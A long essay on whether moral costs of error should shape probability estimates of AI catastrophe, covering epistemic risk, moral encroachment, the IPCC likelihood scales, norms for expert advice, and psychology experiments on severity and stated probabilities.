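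The surcharge raises the prior. It is a simple case of a kind of measure Babic mentions, in which the penalty includes a fixed amount that depends on which outcome occurs. But the surcharge applies whatever a person believed, so it represents how bad the catastrophe is, not how bad it is to be wrong about it. If she lets it determine her prior, she does what Jeffrey found so strange in the minimax rule.

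### Whether inaccuracy has an ethical cost

The penalties in these measures do not appear to be ethical. A person who gave a credence of 0.05 to an event that then happened receives a Brier penalty of 0.9025, whether the event was extinction or rain. A mathematician with no practical interests might dislike one sort of error more than the other. In Babic's example, a researcher who wrongly dismisses a highly informative hypothesis may lose years, while one who wrongly pursues it will discover the mistake from later experiments.

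Babic also allows practical reasons for choosing a measure of accuracy, and he regards this as a strength of the theory. A weather forecaster may reasonably care more about missing a tornado than about raising a false alarm, and Babic considers that a perfectly good reason to choose one measure over another.

A little arithmetic shows how such reasons could enter. Suppose a person takes precautions whenever her credence in a disaster exceeds some threshold t. Let a needless precaution count as a loss of t and a missed disaster as a loss of 1 − t, because losses in that ratio make t the right threshold. If we add up her losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight and double the result, we get the Brier score. If we give more weight to the low thresholds, which suit decisions where missing a disaster is the worse mistake, we can get Joyce's measure. An accuracy measure can therefore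 summarize the losses from error in all the decisions a credence might guide, and Rudner's ethical considerations could reach the prior in this way.

Attitudes to error would affect only the prior, though. Once a person has a credence and receives evidence, she should revise it in the same way whichever strictly proper measure of accuracy she uses. Logic also does not require her to minimise epistemic risk. She could instead choose the prior that treats the possibilities most simply, or one that has worked well in comparable cases. Babic describes how attitudes to error relate to choices of prior, but does not prescribe a particular attitude.

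### Risk in the choice of a starting point

Pettigrew agrees that rational people can differ in their attitudes to epistemic risk, but he puts the attitude into the rule by which a person picks her prior, because a strictly proper measure always favours the credence one already has. The simplest such rule comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. A person using it weights each prior's accuracy in the best case by λ and in the worst case by 1 − λ, then picks the prior with the highest total. A cautious person has a low λ.

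Suppose there are three possibilities: extinction, a lesser catastrophe, and neither. Pettigrew shows that anyone whose λ is 1/3 or less will divide her credence equally among them. Someone with a λ of 3/4 will give one possibility 3/4 and the other two 1/8 each. Now suppose both people receive the same evidence, which is five times as probable if humanity survives, with or without a lesser catastrophe, as it is if humanity goes extinct.

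| Starting attitude | Prior for extinction | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Bold, and favours extinction | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Bold, and favours another outcome | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The three people follow the rules of probability perfectly and agree on the evidence and its strength, yet they reach probabilities of 9, 38 and 3 per cent. On Pettigrew's view, all of them are rational. Further evidence of the same kind would bring their probabilities closer together in absolute terms, but human extinction cannot be tested by trial, so evidence about its probability will remain indirect.

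The table also shows that the badness of extinction has little to do with which credences people adopt. The two bold people have the same attitude to risk, and nothing in that attitude determines which outcome gets the high credence. Under Hurwicz's rule, a prior's score depends only on how accurate it would be in its best and worst cases, not on what happens to anyone in those cases. So if Pettigrew is right, two experts may disagree about p(doom) because of temperament, which seriously weakens the hope that evidence alone will determine the number. But temperament in this sense is not an ethical judgment about the costs of error, so it does not support Rudner's claim that scientists must make such judgments.

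The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz prefers to build aversion to error into the accuracy measure and to drop the requirement that the measure be strictly proper when choosing a prior. On his proposal, someone who really hates being wrong should feel uneasy about a credence of 0.01 in a far-fetched sceptical scenario and prefer a higher, more cautious one. Applied to AI, this would lead error-averse people to raise very low estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and presumably to lower very high ones.

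Babic (2025), reviewing Pettigrew's *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* under the same title, raises a more basic difficulty. Rules for picking a prior are useful only to someone who can pick one, and Babic thinks people cannot choose their beliefs as they choose between practical options. He would use epistemic risk to assess credences from the outside. One can say that Alice's credences are riskier than Gigi's without telling either of them what to think. If he is right about belief, we could at most use a taste for epistemic risk to describe a p(doom) of 0.05 that somebody already holds. The objection has less force against numbers that an analyst deliberately constructs, since she does choose her starting point.

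Pettigrew, like Jeffrey, places the moral question in the decision to act. He discusses W. K. Clifford's shipowner, who talks himself into believing that his old ship is seaworthy and sends it out with emigrants aboard, and then a case that fits his theory better. A woman has a high prior for a consistent but false conspiracy theory about vaccines, updates it correctly on evidence that hardly counts against it, and destroys a clinic's vaccine stock. Fifty people fall ill and two die. Pettigrew accepts that her credences may be rational but holds that her act is still wrong, because people who act for others ought to consider those others' attitudes to risk, and few of them would accept the epistemic risks behind her prior. An AI developer who is sure that his systems are safe could be in her position if his confidence comes from a bold prior that most of the people he endangers would reject.

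### Whether moral stakes affect what to believe

According to the thesis of moral encroachment, moral considerations can affect what it is rational to believe even when the evidence stays the same. The standard examples involve stereotypes. Pettigrew imagines part of a university with 200 academics, one of whom is a woman, and 200 administrators, of whom 150 are women. A visitor meets a woman in the lobby and concludes that she is an administrator. The probability that he is right is 150/151, or more than 0.99, but she is the academic. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder have argued that such a belief can wrong a person even if the believer never acts on it or tells anyone.

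*Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* (Babic and Johnson King 2019) describes the resulting dispute. Some philosophers hold that morality forbids such inferences while rationality sometimes requires them, creating a tragic conflict. Others answer that the inferences can also be irrational, and moral encroachment is one way to explain how. In a moderate form of moral encroachment, the visitor needs more evidence before he may believe outright that the woman is an administrator, because a mistake would be morally bad, but his credence remains 150/151. Jeffrey could accept this, because it applies Rudner's argument to private belief and leaves the probability unchanged. In a stronger form, moral encroachment changes the credence itself, so the visitor ought to be only, say, 0.9 confident.

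James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson argue in *Belief, Credence, and Moral Encroachment* (2021) that anyone who thinks a belief can itself wrong someone, and is less rational for that reason, should think the same of credences, because the main arguments for the thesis apply equally to both. If the woman has a complaint against a visitor who believes that she is an administrator, it is hard to see why she would have none against a visitor who is 99 per cent confident of it. Fritz and Jackson conclude that one should accept encroachment on both belief and credence or on neither. Their argument does not apply to people who accept the moderate form because acting on a false belief might do harm, since those people never claimed that the belief itself wrongs anyone.

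Philosophers who think that only evidence and other considerations about truth bear on rational belief will take the argument as a reason to reject encroachment on both. They can point out that the stronger form conflicts with the visitor's other opinions. If he ought to be 0.9 confident that each of the 151 women he might meet in the building is an administrator, he ought to expect about 15 of them to be academics, although he knows that exactly one is. To satisfy his moral scruple, he must either be inconsistent or disregard something he knows. On this view, he owes it to the woman to ask what she does before he treats her as an administrator, and this duty concerns how he gathers evidence and acts.

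The case for the stronger form rests largely on intuitions that not everyone shares. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, discuss COMPAS, an algorithm that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. It gave a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours a much higher risk score than a white man with convictions for armed robbery. One of them finds it very intuitive that the score by itself wronged her. The other does not find it intuitive that the score would have wronged her if nobody had learned of it or acted on it.

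AI catastrophe shares high stakes with the cases that interest these philosophers, but an estimate of p(doom) is not a belief about any particular person, so nobody is in the position of the woman in the lobby or the defendant. Brad Armendt's *Stakes and Beliefs* (2010) explores the idea that the strength of a person's belief may vary with what she thinks depends on its truth. The usual theories of credence assume that it does not. If it does, an expert might have a credence of 0.05 in catastrophe over dinner and 0.15 when she has to sign a release form. Jeffrey's plan of giving the same probability to the legislator, the insurer and the laboratory would then fail, because the expert would have no single probability to give them.

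Many such cases can be explained more simply if higher stakes raise a person's threshold for acting without changing her credence. In Jeffrey's own example of a frozen lake, someone will bet at odds of up to 4 to 1 that the ice is thick enough to skate on, which indicates a credence of 0.8. She can match the size of a bet to her confidence, but she must either skate or not. If she takes the bet but stays off the ice, she need not have become less confident that it is thick enough, because skating has higher stakes and so requires more confidence.

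Encroachment on credence faces a further problem when mistakes in both directions would be grave, as they may be with AI. A person who thinks so can withhold outright belief, neither accepting nor rejecting the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. She can't do the same with a precise credence, because lowering her credence in a catastrophe raises her credence that there will be none. To adjust her credence for moral stakes, she would first have to decide which mistake is worse and by how much. Jeffrey's scheme already uses that judgment to set the threshold for action, so if she also lets it alter the probability, she counts the same harms twice.

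## Philosophical arguments about how a probability is reported

An expert whose credence is free of ethical considerations still has to report it in words or figures that other people will act on. In Jeffrey's scheme this step hardly matters, because the physician and the veterinarian receive the probability just as the scientist holds it. Some of his later critics are willing to grant that the scientist's credence can be value-free, but argue that values enter when she reports it.

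### Converting a credence into a label

Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion by generalising his assumption about how scientists must communicate. Rudner assumed that they must accept or reject a hypothesis, whereas Steele assumes only that their audience expects advice in some standard form, which may not match what the adviser thinks. Converting a credence into that form can mislead the audience in either direction.

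Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, quote Steele's example of a scientist who must report either medium or high confidence in a claim. Steele argues that, to choose, the scientist has to guess which policies each answer would lead to and consider how those policies would turn out if the claim is true and if it is false. The scientist thereby commits to "an evaluation of the desirability of outcomes".

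The best-known standard form is the likelihood scale that the IPCC gave the authors of its fifth assessment. Parker reproduces it:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |

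Some of the ranges lie inside others, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". Parker explains that a term means current knowledge gives the authors no reason to favour any value in its range over the rest, and that it does not stand for one particular probability in that range.

Suppose an expert on AI has to use this scale, and her credence in a catastrophe is a range from 6 to 12 per cent. "Very unlikely" stops at 10 per cent, so it leaves out the top of her range. "Unlikely" covers her whole range but extends to 33 per cent, almost three times her upper limit. It may also mislead a listener who knows the scale, because he may conclude from her not saying "very unlikely" that she puts the probability between 10 and 33 per cent.

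A legislator who takes the middle of the range he infers from an expert's wording will arrive at 5 per cent if she calls disaster "very unlikely" and 21.5 per cent if she calls it "unlikely". If he treats AI systems as unsafe when the probability of disaster exceeds 10 per cent, he will restrict them only in the second case. The expert's evidence doesn't tell her which label to use. On Steele's account, she has to ask a version of Rudner's question, namely whether needless restrictions would be worse than failing to impose necessary ones.

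She could avoid the problem by saying "6 to 12 per cent", so the strength of Steele's argument depends on how coarse the required form is. Rounding to the nearest whole per cent can mislead a listener by at most half a point, which would change few decisions, whereas having to choose between two adverbs can shift the listener's estimate by 16 points.

### What the numbers on the scale measure

Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, traces several of the panel's claims back to the studies behind them and finds that the numbers do not all measure the same thing. "Very unlikely" may therefore not always report what the panel's authors believe.

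One claim in the fifth assessment is that greenhouse gases "likely" caused between 0.5 and 1.3 °C of warming from 1951 to 2010. The range comes from 90 per cent confidence intervals in two studies. In the long run, 90 per cent of such intervals contain the true value, but it doesn't follow that any particular interval has a 90 per cent probability of containing it, for much the same reason that a significance level isn't the share of accepted claims that are false.

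The panel also judged that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, is "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. That range comes from Bayesian studies, which do calculate a probability for the claim itself. But their priors came from sources such as surveys of experts, or from formulas designed to assume as little as possible, so the results are not the credences of the people who wrote the assessment either.

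The panel combined Bayesian and classical results to estimate the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019. A Bayesian study gave 0.89–1.17 °C, a classical one gave 0.92–1.30 °C, and a third study gave 0.94–1.22 °C. The panel took the narrowest range in tenths of a degree that covered all three, 0.8–1.3 °C, and called it "likely".

Dethier concludes that a likelihood on this scale is only a score for how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to the best available method. Such scores let the panel compare studies that use different statistics, but they make it harder to work out what a likelihood means for a decision. This complicates Jeffrey's division of labour, because the threshold F/(F + M) applies to credences, and its derivation doesn't justify a legislator in comparing it with a confidence level.

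Nobody can measure a long-run frequency of AI catastrophes, so an AI expert who used the scale would be reporting a judgment. Her "very unlikely" would look the same as the climate panel's, although she had reached it differently. If she were one of fifty authors who negotiated the wording, it might be unclear whose judgment the phrase expressed, and it might not match any author's credence. Parker describes experts as "owning" an estimate when they agree that it accurately depicts what they know, but she notes that Winsberg seems to doubt whether the idea applies to groups.

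### Uncertainty about the estimate itself

The IPCC's second scale, for confidence, grades how good and how consistent the evidence is. The IPCC tells its authors not to treat confidence as a probability, but they often use the two scales together. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC called a climate sensitivity below 1 °C "extremely unlikely" with high confidence, and one above 6 °C "very unlikely" with only medium confidence. An AI expert could likewise give the probability of catastrophe as "6 to 12 per cent, with low confidence", to warn listeners that the range itself might be wrong.

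Heather Douglas doubts that such warnings remove the need for moral judgment. Her version of Rudner's rejoinder, as Parker outlines it, starts from the premise that every estimate of uncertainty is itself somewhat uncertain. Whoever offers an estimate implies that this second-order uncertainty does not matter much. But whether it matters depends on how bad the consequences of an inaccurate estimate would be, so offering the estimate involves a value judgment. Douglas also makes the stronger claim that scientists ought to weigh those consequences explicitly, because everyone has a general duty to consider what their actions may lead to.

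Wide ranges weaken Winsberg's argument about climate models, but Parker thinks they do not weaken this one. She also finds that climate scientists worry about the same problem. Some object to precise probabilities partly because planners who take the figures at face value may make worse decisions that harm people. The report on the British climate projections advised users to rely on the distribution between the 10 and 90 per cent levels but not beyond, although elsewhere it acknowledged leaving out some significant sources of uncertainty. In Parker's view, experts sometimes offer estimates they do not fully accept as their own. A rule like the British report's would be little use for AI, since an outcome with a probability of 5 per cent lies entirely in the part of the distribution that users are told not to rely on.

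Douglas holds that "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment", which seems too strong. Expected losses rise in proportion to the probability, so a legislator who minimises them will act the same way whether an expert's credence is exactly 9 per cent or spread evenly from 6 to 12 per cent, whatever the legislator stands to lose. The second-order uncertainty is unimportant here for arithmetical reasons. It becomes important if the legislator can postpone the decision, because research might move the expert towards 6 or 12 per cent. The arithmetic also assumes that the expert spreads her confidence evenly over the range, and Steel would say that her evidence may not justify doing so.

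Two philosophers whom Parker mentions doubt that the argument succeeds against Jeffrey. Sandra Mitchell thinks it rests on confusing belief with action. Winsberg points out that for Jeffrey people always have precise degrees of belief, which their bets can reveal, so they have no second-order uncertainty to ignore. But even a person with a precise credence has to decide how much to tell others about the evidence behind it. Parker leaves open whether someone who has done her best to represent her uncertainty has any further duty to consider the consequences of being wrong.

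### Hedging until the claim is safe

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that critics of the ideal give scientists too few options. As he reconstructs their argument, it assumes that policy-makers can use only unhedged claims, such as "dioxins cause cancer" or "dioxins do not cause cancer". Betz finds the argument strong if one grants that assumption, but he rejects the assumption because hedged claims can guide policy too. A scientist can give a range, repeat her analysis with several models and report all the results, say that something is possible or plausible, or make her conclusion conditional on an assumption she doesn't endorse. Jeffrey had offered only probabilities, whereas Betz's options also cover cases in which scientists know too little to state one.

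The critics can answer that a hedged claim might also be wrong. Betz replies that a scientist can weaken her claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks the only remaining doubt is the kind a sceptic might raise about the existence of the external world, and that nobody needs to weigh the social consequences of being wrong about that before speaking.

A wider range is safer to report but less informative. The AI expert might regard "between 6 and 12 per cent" as open to reasonable doubt and retreat to "between 1 and 50 per cent", which is useless to a legislator whose threshold is 10 per cent. If the expert must report a range that no reasonable colleague would dispute, it may be too wide to help anyone.

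"Beyond reasonable doubt" is also a threshold. Criminal courts demand this much certainty because convicting an innocent person seems worse than acquitting a guilty one, and a scientist who says only what is beyond reasonable doubt likewise treats a false statement as worse than silence. Betz could answer, in the spirit of Levi, that the scientific community sets this standard once for all claims and the individual adviser only applies it. That protects the adviser's neutrality, but the standard may still suit warnings poorly. In a paper on climate economics, Frank argues that economists who ignore or play down catastrophic risks when they describe uncertainty probably fail in their duties as policy advisers. A hedge in Betz's sense would have to mention such risks even when nobody can quantify them.

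Betz also argues that a scientist who faces two equally good options could roll a die, and that it is hard to say which ethical view she would adopt by doing so. This applies to Steele's example, since the AI expert could toss a coin between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The reply answers the claim that value judgments are inevitable, but not Douglas's claim that scientists ought to make them, because most people would think it irresponsible to toss a coin if one of the labels could lead to many deaths.

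Frank (2017), in *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, takes a middle position, arguing that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable under two conditions. The choice of methods must add very little higher-order uncertainty, and scientists and decision-makers must be unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the stated probabilities. Jeffrey's vaccine inspectors come close to meeting both conditions. They can use sampling theory to calculate how often their test will miss a bad batch, and they report to professionals who want that information. Frank argues that conditions in climate science are less favourable.

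Estimates of AI catastrophe depend heavily on which steps an analyst includes, and there is no record of past catastrophes to test analysts' methods against. Many people also have a commercial or political interest in making the number look large or small. Even specialists can misunderstand a reported probability. In the survey *Confidence Levels and Likelihood Terms in IPCC Reports*, specialists' readings of the IPCC's terms only partly matched the official ranges.

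### Accurate beliefs or good policy

Steele's argument assumes that when the evidence doesn't settle what an adviser should say, she can choose her words only by considering the policies they would lead to. Blessenohl and Sarikaya offer her another way to choose. They compare three norms for scientists who advise policy-makers. Under Precision, scientists should say only what they have a high credence in. Under Policy, they should say whatever they expect to have the best consequences for policy. Under Accuracy, they should say whatever they expect to make their listeners' credences most accurate. The scientist calculates expected accuracy from her own credence, with a rule such as the Brier score, so following Accuracy means bringing her listeners' credences as close as possible to hers.

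The three norms lead to different choices for the expert with a credence of 6 to 12 per cent. Under Precision, she should say "unlikely", because she is not confident that the probability is below 10 per cent. Under Accuracy, she should say "very unlikely" if that label will leave the listener at 5 per cent and "unlikely" will leave the listener at 21.5 per cent, because 5 is closer to every value in her range, even 12. Under Policy, the choice depends on whether she wants the restrictions. To follow Accuracy, she has to predict how people will react to words, which is an empirical question, but she doesn't have to judge how bad a catastrophe would be. Steele is therefore wrong if she means that only a judgment about outcomes could settle which label to use.

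Blessenohl and Sarikaya defend Accuracy against Policy on grounds of procedural justice. A policy-maker who listens to a campaigner's moral arguments can reject them and keep to her own views. If a scientist says "the pollutant is toxic" partly because she favours regulation, her moral views affect the decision without changing the policy-maker's moral views. The policy-maker could avoid this influence only by ignoring scientists, which would be reckless, and they think it is unjust to leave an elected official with no other choice. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, likewise defends Jeffrey's reply, partly by pointing to a tension between principles of science ethics and letting values influence science through inductive risk.

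Supporters of Policy have several answers. Scientists could declare their values so that policy-makers can allow for them, but Blessenohl and Sarikaya doubt that a layperson could work out what the scientist would otherwise have said. They add that a scientist who wanted to improve policy would have little reason to help others undo her efforts. A public body could set standards of evidence for everyone, but an official who had voted against those standards would still have to accept advice based on them. The values of many advisers might cancel out, but Blessenohl and Sarikaya cite a survey in which 81 per cent of American scientists supported or leaned towards the Democratic Party, compared with 52 per cent of the public. If AI experts also differ from the public in how they weigh extinction against lost progress, consulting more of them will not remove the difference.

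The accuracy norm has problems of its own, the worst being that it can require lying. Blessenohl and Sarikaya give the example of a sceptical policy-maker who asks whether there is any evidence that a pollutant is harmless. There is a little, but hearing about it would leave him with far too low a credence that the pollutant is dangerous. They reply that exposed lies destroy trust and so make credences less accurate in the long run. They also consider adding an outright ban on lying to the norm. Without one, scientists and lobbyists might each exaggerate to offset the other.

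The same reasoning applies to numbers. Suppose the AI expert's credence is 5 per cent and she expects legislators to halve any alarming figure they hear. To leave them with an accurate credence, she should say 10 per cent. Her report would then be twice her credence even though she had not weighed how bad extinction would be, so a gap between the two does not by itself show that ethical values influenced the report. The advice also depends on who is listening. Blessenohl and Sarikaya give priority to the person who asked, but an expert who states her p(doom) in a public interview speaks to legislators, investors and frightened teenagers at once, and no single number will bring all of them to 5 per cent.

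### The effect of a one-sided penalty

A report shaped by the costs of error would look different from one shaped by the wish to inform, and a simple model shows how different. Let p be the expert's credence in a catastrophe and r the probability she reports. The weighted penalty that would have moved a credence of 0.05 to about 0.34 can act on her report instead, and the weight need not be 10. If she counts the squared error of her report w times as heavily when the catastrophe happens, because people who heard too low a number will have failed to prepare, she expects a penalty of

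wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to r is zero:

−2wp(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r = 0.

Solving for r gives her best report:

r = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

If w is 1, the formula reduces to r = p, so she reports her credence. The table shows her best report for other weights when her credence is 0.05.

| Weight on the error if the catastrophe happens (w) | Best report (r) |
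|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 99 | 0.84 |

In terms of odds, the formula simplifies to r/(1 − r) = w × p/(1 − p). A credence of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19, and a weight of 10 turns them into 10 to 19. A listener who knows the weight can divide the reported odds by it to recover the credence, so declaring one's values would work perfectly here. But real advisers are unlikely to have a single, constant weight to declare.

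A listener who doesn't know the weight will count the costs of error twice. A legislator who thinks that missing a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as restricting AI needlessly should act when the probability exceeds 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. If the expert has multiplied the odds by 10 before reporting them, the legislator will act whenever the expert's credence exceeds odds of 1 to 90, or about 1.1 per cent. She will behave as if a missed catastrophe were 90 times as bad, which she doesn't believe. Blessenohl and Sarikaya consider this kind of influence unjust.

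The formula describes what a value-laden report would look like, but it is not evidence that any expert makes one. A stated p(doom) of 0.34 could come from a credence of 0.05 and a weight of 10, from a credence of 0.15 and a weight of 3, or from a credence of 0.34 reported unchanged. The weight can also be less than 1. An expert with a credence of 0.05 who thought a false alarm 10 times as harmful as false reassurance would report about 0.005.

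## Experiments on whether severe outcomes raise probability estimates

To test whether the costs of error alter stated probabilities, psychologists show two groups the same evidence, tell one that the event would be terrible and the other that it would be a nuisance, and compare their estimates. Real hazards make poor test cases because the worse ones also tend to be rarer, and people overestimate the probability of rare events in general. Radiographers overestimate the probability that a lesion is a malignant tumour, and weather forecasters overestimate the probability of severe weather, but both events are rare, so these errors do not by themselves show that fear raises estimates.

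### Poisoned apples and sour ones

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem by using a fictional orchard. People saw grids of 2,236 coloured cells, each standing for an apple tree, with yellow cells for trees that bore bad apples. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there. The other group read that the bad apples were sour. Everyone saw the same three grids, in which yellow trees made up less than 5 per cent, half, and more than 90 per cent of the orchard. They then estimated the chance that an apple the girl picked at random would be bad, on a scale with steps of 5 percentage points.

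The experimenters excluded 27 of the 100 participants in the first run, for reasons such as being under 18 or ranking the three grids in the wrong order. They then repeated the experiment with new people, and once more with different colours and proportions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Average rise when the apples were poisonous | Share of the variation between people that severity explained |
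|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 5 points | 9% |
| Exact repeat | 100 | 3 points | 4% |
| New colours and proportions | 227 | 3 points | 2% |

The rises in points are averages over the three grids, calculated from the test statistics. The effect is small, and the two repeats only just reached the usual 5 per cent significance level, but it went in the same direction each time. On the sparsest grid, even people who read about sour apples put the chance at 13 per cent, when the true figure was below 5. Difficulty in judging small proportions therefore distorted the estimates more than the mention of poison did.

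It is unclear what such a rise would mean for a small p(doom). A rise from 50 to 54 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.17, which would turn 5 per cent into a little under 6. A weight of 10 in the penalty formula would turn it into 34. But the rises did not differ reliably between the three grids, so severity may add points instead of multiplying odds, in which case 5 per cent would become about 9. An answer scale with steps of 5 points is too coarse to distinguish the two.

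### When nobody can act on the estimate

Harris also tested a worse outcome, in a scenario where a bomber running out of fuel has to drop its bomb somewhere inside a circle on a map. The circle contains a river, where the bomb would do no harm, and dry land. One group read that the land was a city and that the explosion would kill everyone in it, and the other read that it was empty fields. The two groups' estimates of the chance of hitting land did not differ reliably, either in a first version with 61 people or in a redesigned one with 110. Both samples were too small to have a good chance of detecting a rise of 3 points, which would have required well over 100 people in each group. Still, it is striking that the threat to a whole city had no visible effect when the threat to one girl had raised the estimates.

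Harris and his colleagues think the difference lies in whether anyone can still affect the outcome. The bomb will fall whatever anyone estimates, but the farmer could keep his daughter out of the orchard. To test this, they told 192 people that the apples were poisonous and varied only the farmer's options. Some read that he had tried everything and had no feasible options left. Others read that he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting the girl, and had asked for an estimate to help him decide. Estimates averaged about 3 points higher when he was considering the fence, although there was no difference on the grid where nearly all the trees were poisonous.

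A further experiment, with 205 people, varied severity and control together. In the scenario, the Royal Air Force wanted to train pilots over an area where debris might fall on a town or, in the milder version, on wasteland. In one version it had no other airspace, and in the other it was still considering the site and had asked for an estimate. Severity raised the estimates only when the choice of site was open. The standard test for whether control changed the effect of severity was not significant, so this result is weaker than it sounds. Harris and colleagues relied instead on planned comparisons and on a test of the overall pattern they had predicted.

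### Asymmetric costs of over- and underestimating

Their explanation is close to Rudner's argument. A farmer who hears too low a number may leave the orchard open and lose his daughter, whereas one who hears too high a number puts up a fence he did not need. People therefore raise their estimates, because overestimating does less harm. When the farmer can do nothing, neither mistake changes what happens, so people have no reason to raise the estimate.

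Fear alone explains the results less well. Lerner and Keltner found in an earlier study that frightened people become more pessimistic about the future. But the apples are equally deadly whether or not the farmer can build a fence, and people tend to be more afraid of things they can't control. Fear should therefore have raised the estimates most when he couldn't build one. The experiments suggest that people respond to the costs of error and not simply to how dreadful the outcome is.

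When the outcome was controllable, participants also learned that somebody wanted their estimate. They may have answered differently simply because they were advising a worried father, without considering the consequences of an underestimate. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to vary the request for advice and the possibility of action separately.

The psychologist Elke Weber had already proposed a more general version of the explanation in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994). She argued that people judging any uncertain quantity are sensitive to the consequences of getting it wrong, and that overestimates and underestimates often have different consequences. In one of her examples, Birnbaum and Stegner asked people to judge the "true" value of a used car from several estimates. Those acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates,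 and those acting for the seller gave more weight to the high ones.

Weber illustrates the model with an old Volvo that a trusted mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. If the mechanic's figure gets 70 per cent of the weight, the average is $2,150. A buyer who fears overpaying subtracts a quarter of the $500 gap between the two valuations and gets $2,025, while a seller who fears accepting too little adds the same amount and gets $2,275. The buyer and seller have the same information and the same opinion of the two sources.

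Weber suggests that people estimate a probability by starting from a best guess and then imagining other values it might have. If the outcome is bad, they imagine more of the higher values, because they fear the results of an underestimate. An AI expert who finds 1, 5 and 20 per cent all defensible, and who worries most about complacency, could spend more time on 20 without noticing and may settle above 5. The account also predicts a downward shift for someone who thinks an overestimate is more harmful, and no shift when both mistakes are equally harmful.

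Weber describes this as a response to the constraints people face, not as faulty reasoning. That is fair when people make estimates for their own decisions. It is less clearly sensible for an adviser to do this, because the listener may count the danger again when deciding.

### Words for probabilities

People often receive probabilities in words, which they interpret according to how common they think the event is. For example, "likely" suggests a higher number for rain in London than in Cairo. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, observed this effect in students and in professional weather forecasters, whom they asked about medical cases.

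In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Weber and Hilton (1990) tested whether severity itself affects the number people assign to a probability phrase. Most participants assigned "a slight chance" a higher number when it described gastric disturbances than when it described skin cancer, because gastric disturbances are more common. Participants who considered themselves equally prone to both gave the higher number to skin cancer.

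But Weber and Hilton did not find this with all their materials. Harris points out that severity had a reliable effect in a set of four scenarios that included a decision about a flu vaccine with possibly life-threatening side effects. In their other scenarios, a doctor mentions a risk at an annual check-up and the patient has nothing to decide. This difference would fit the findings about control, but only one of the four scenarios involved a severe event, so something else about the vaccine story might explain the result. It is also doubtful that the check-up leaves the patient without options, since Weber explains the skin cancer result by suggesting that somebody who underestimates the risk may not get enough medical monitoring.

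In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert explain the effect by politeness. Doctors soften bad news, so a patient who hears that he will "possibly" go deaf may think the doctor is sure of it and is being kind. The study asked people in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" develop insomnia soon, and to imagine the same about deafness, which was about equally common there. For each condition, participants rated how well every probability from 10 to 100 per cent matched what the doctor thought, then said whether he had used the word out of uncertainty or tact. The analysis covered 810 people, all of whom considered deafness the worse news.

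| How the listener understood "possibly" | Best-fitting probability, insomnia | Best-fitting probability, deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| The doctor was being tactful | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Everyone | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Overall, listeners judged "possible" deafness more probable than "possible" insomnia. But 60 per cent of them thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, and only 17 per cent thought so about insomnia. If the share had been 17 per cent for both, the average probability estimate for deafness would have been about 0.58, almost the same as for insomnia. The 295 people who thought he was unsure about both conditions gave nearly the same estimate for each.

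On this explanation, the listeners are trying to work out what the doctor believes, and they sensibly assume that people hedge when they break bad news. Their fear of deafness doesn't influence the probability. But the question about tact came after the ratings, so some people may have given deafness a high number for another reason and then decided that the doctor must have been tactful. Politeness also can't account for the orchard result, where nobody described the risk in words and participants could see the trees.

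Using numbers does not fully solve the problem for listeners. Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, found that context still affected how certain an event seemed to people who had been given experts' numerical forecasts. Other psychologists gave people 30 hazards with stated probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and people rated the same figure as larger when the hazard could cause a catastrophe. They may still have believed the figures, since a person can accept that the chance is 1 in 1,000 and call it "large" because it is more risk than she would tolerate. A listener who calls a p(doom) of 1 per cent high may likewise mean that it is more risk than she would accept.

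### Wishful thinking

If people's feelings about an outcome directly changed how likely they judged it to be, hope should lead them to overestimate the probability of outcomes they want and underestimate the probability of those they dread, including catastrophes. Psychologists have had trouble producing this effect under controlled conditions, although most of us think we have seen it happen.

The clearest laboratory evidence comes from card games. People guess whether the next card will be marked, and they say yes more often if a marked card wins them money. After five experiments on such games, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, concluded that people make hopeful guesses while remaining realistic about the odds. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, also found that desire affects yes-or-no predictions differently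 from judgments of likelihood. Such a guess is a small verdict, so the players are keeping verdict and probability apart much as Jeffrey wanted, though this must be easy when a wrong guess carries no penalty.

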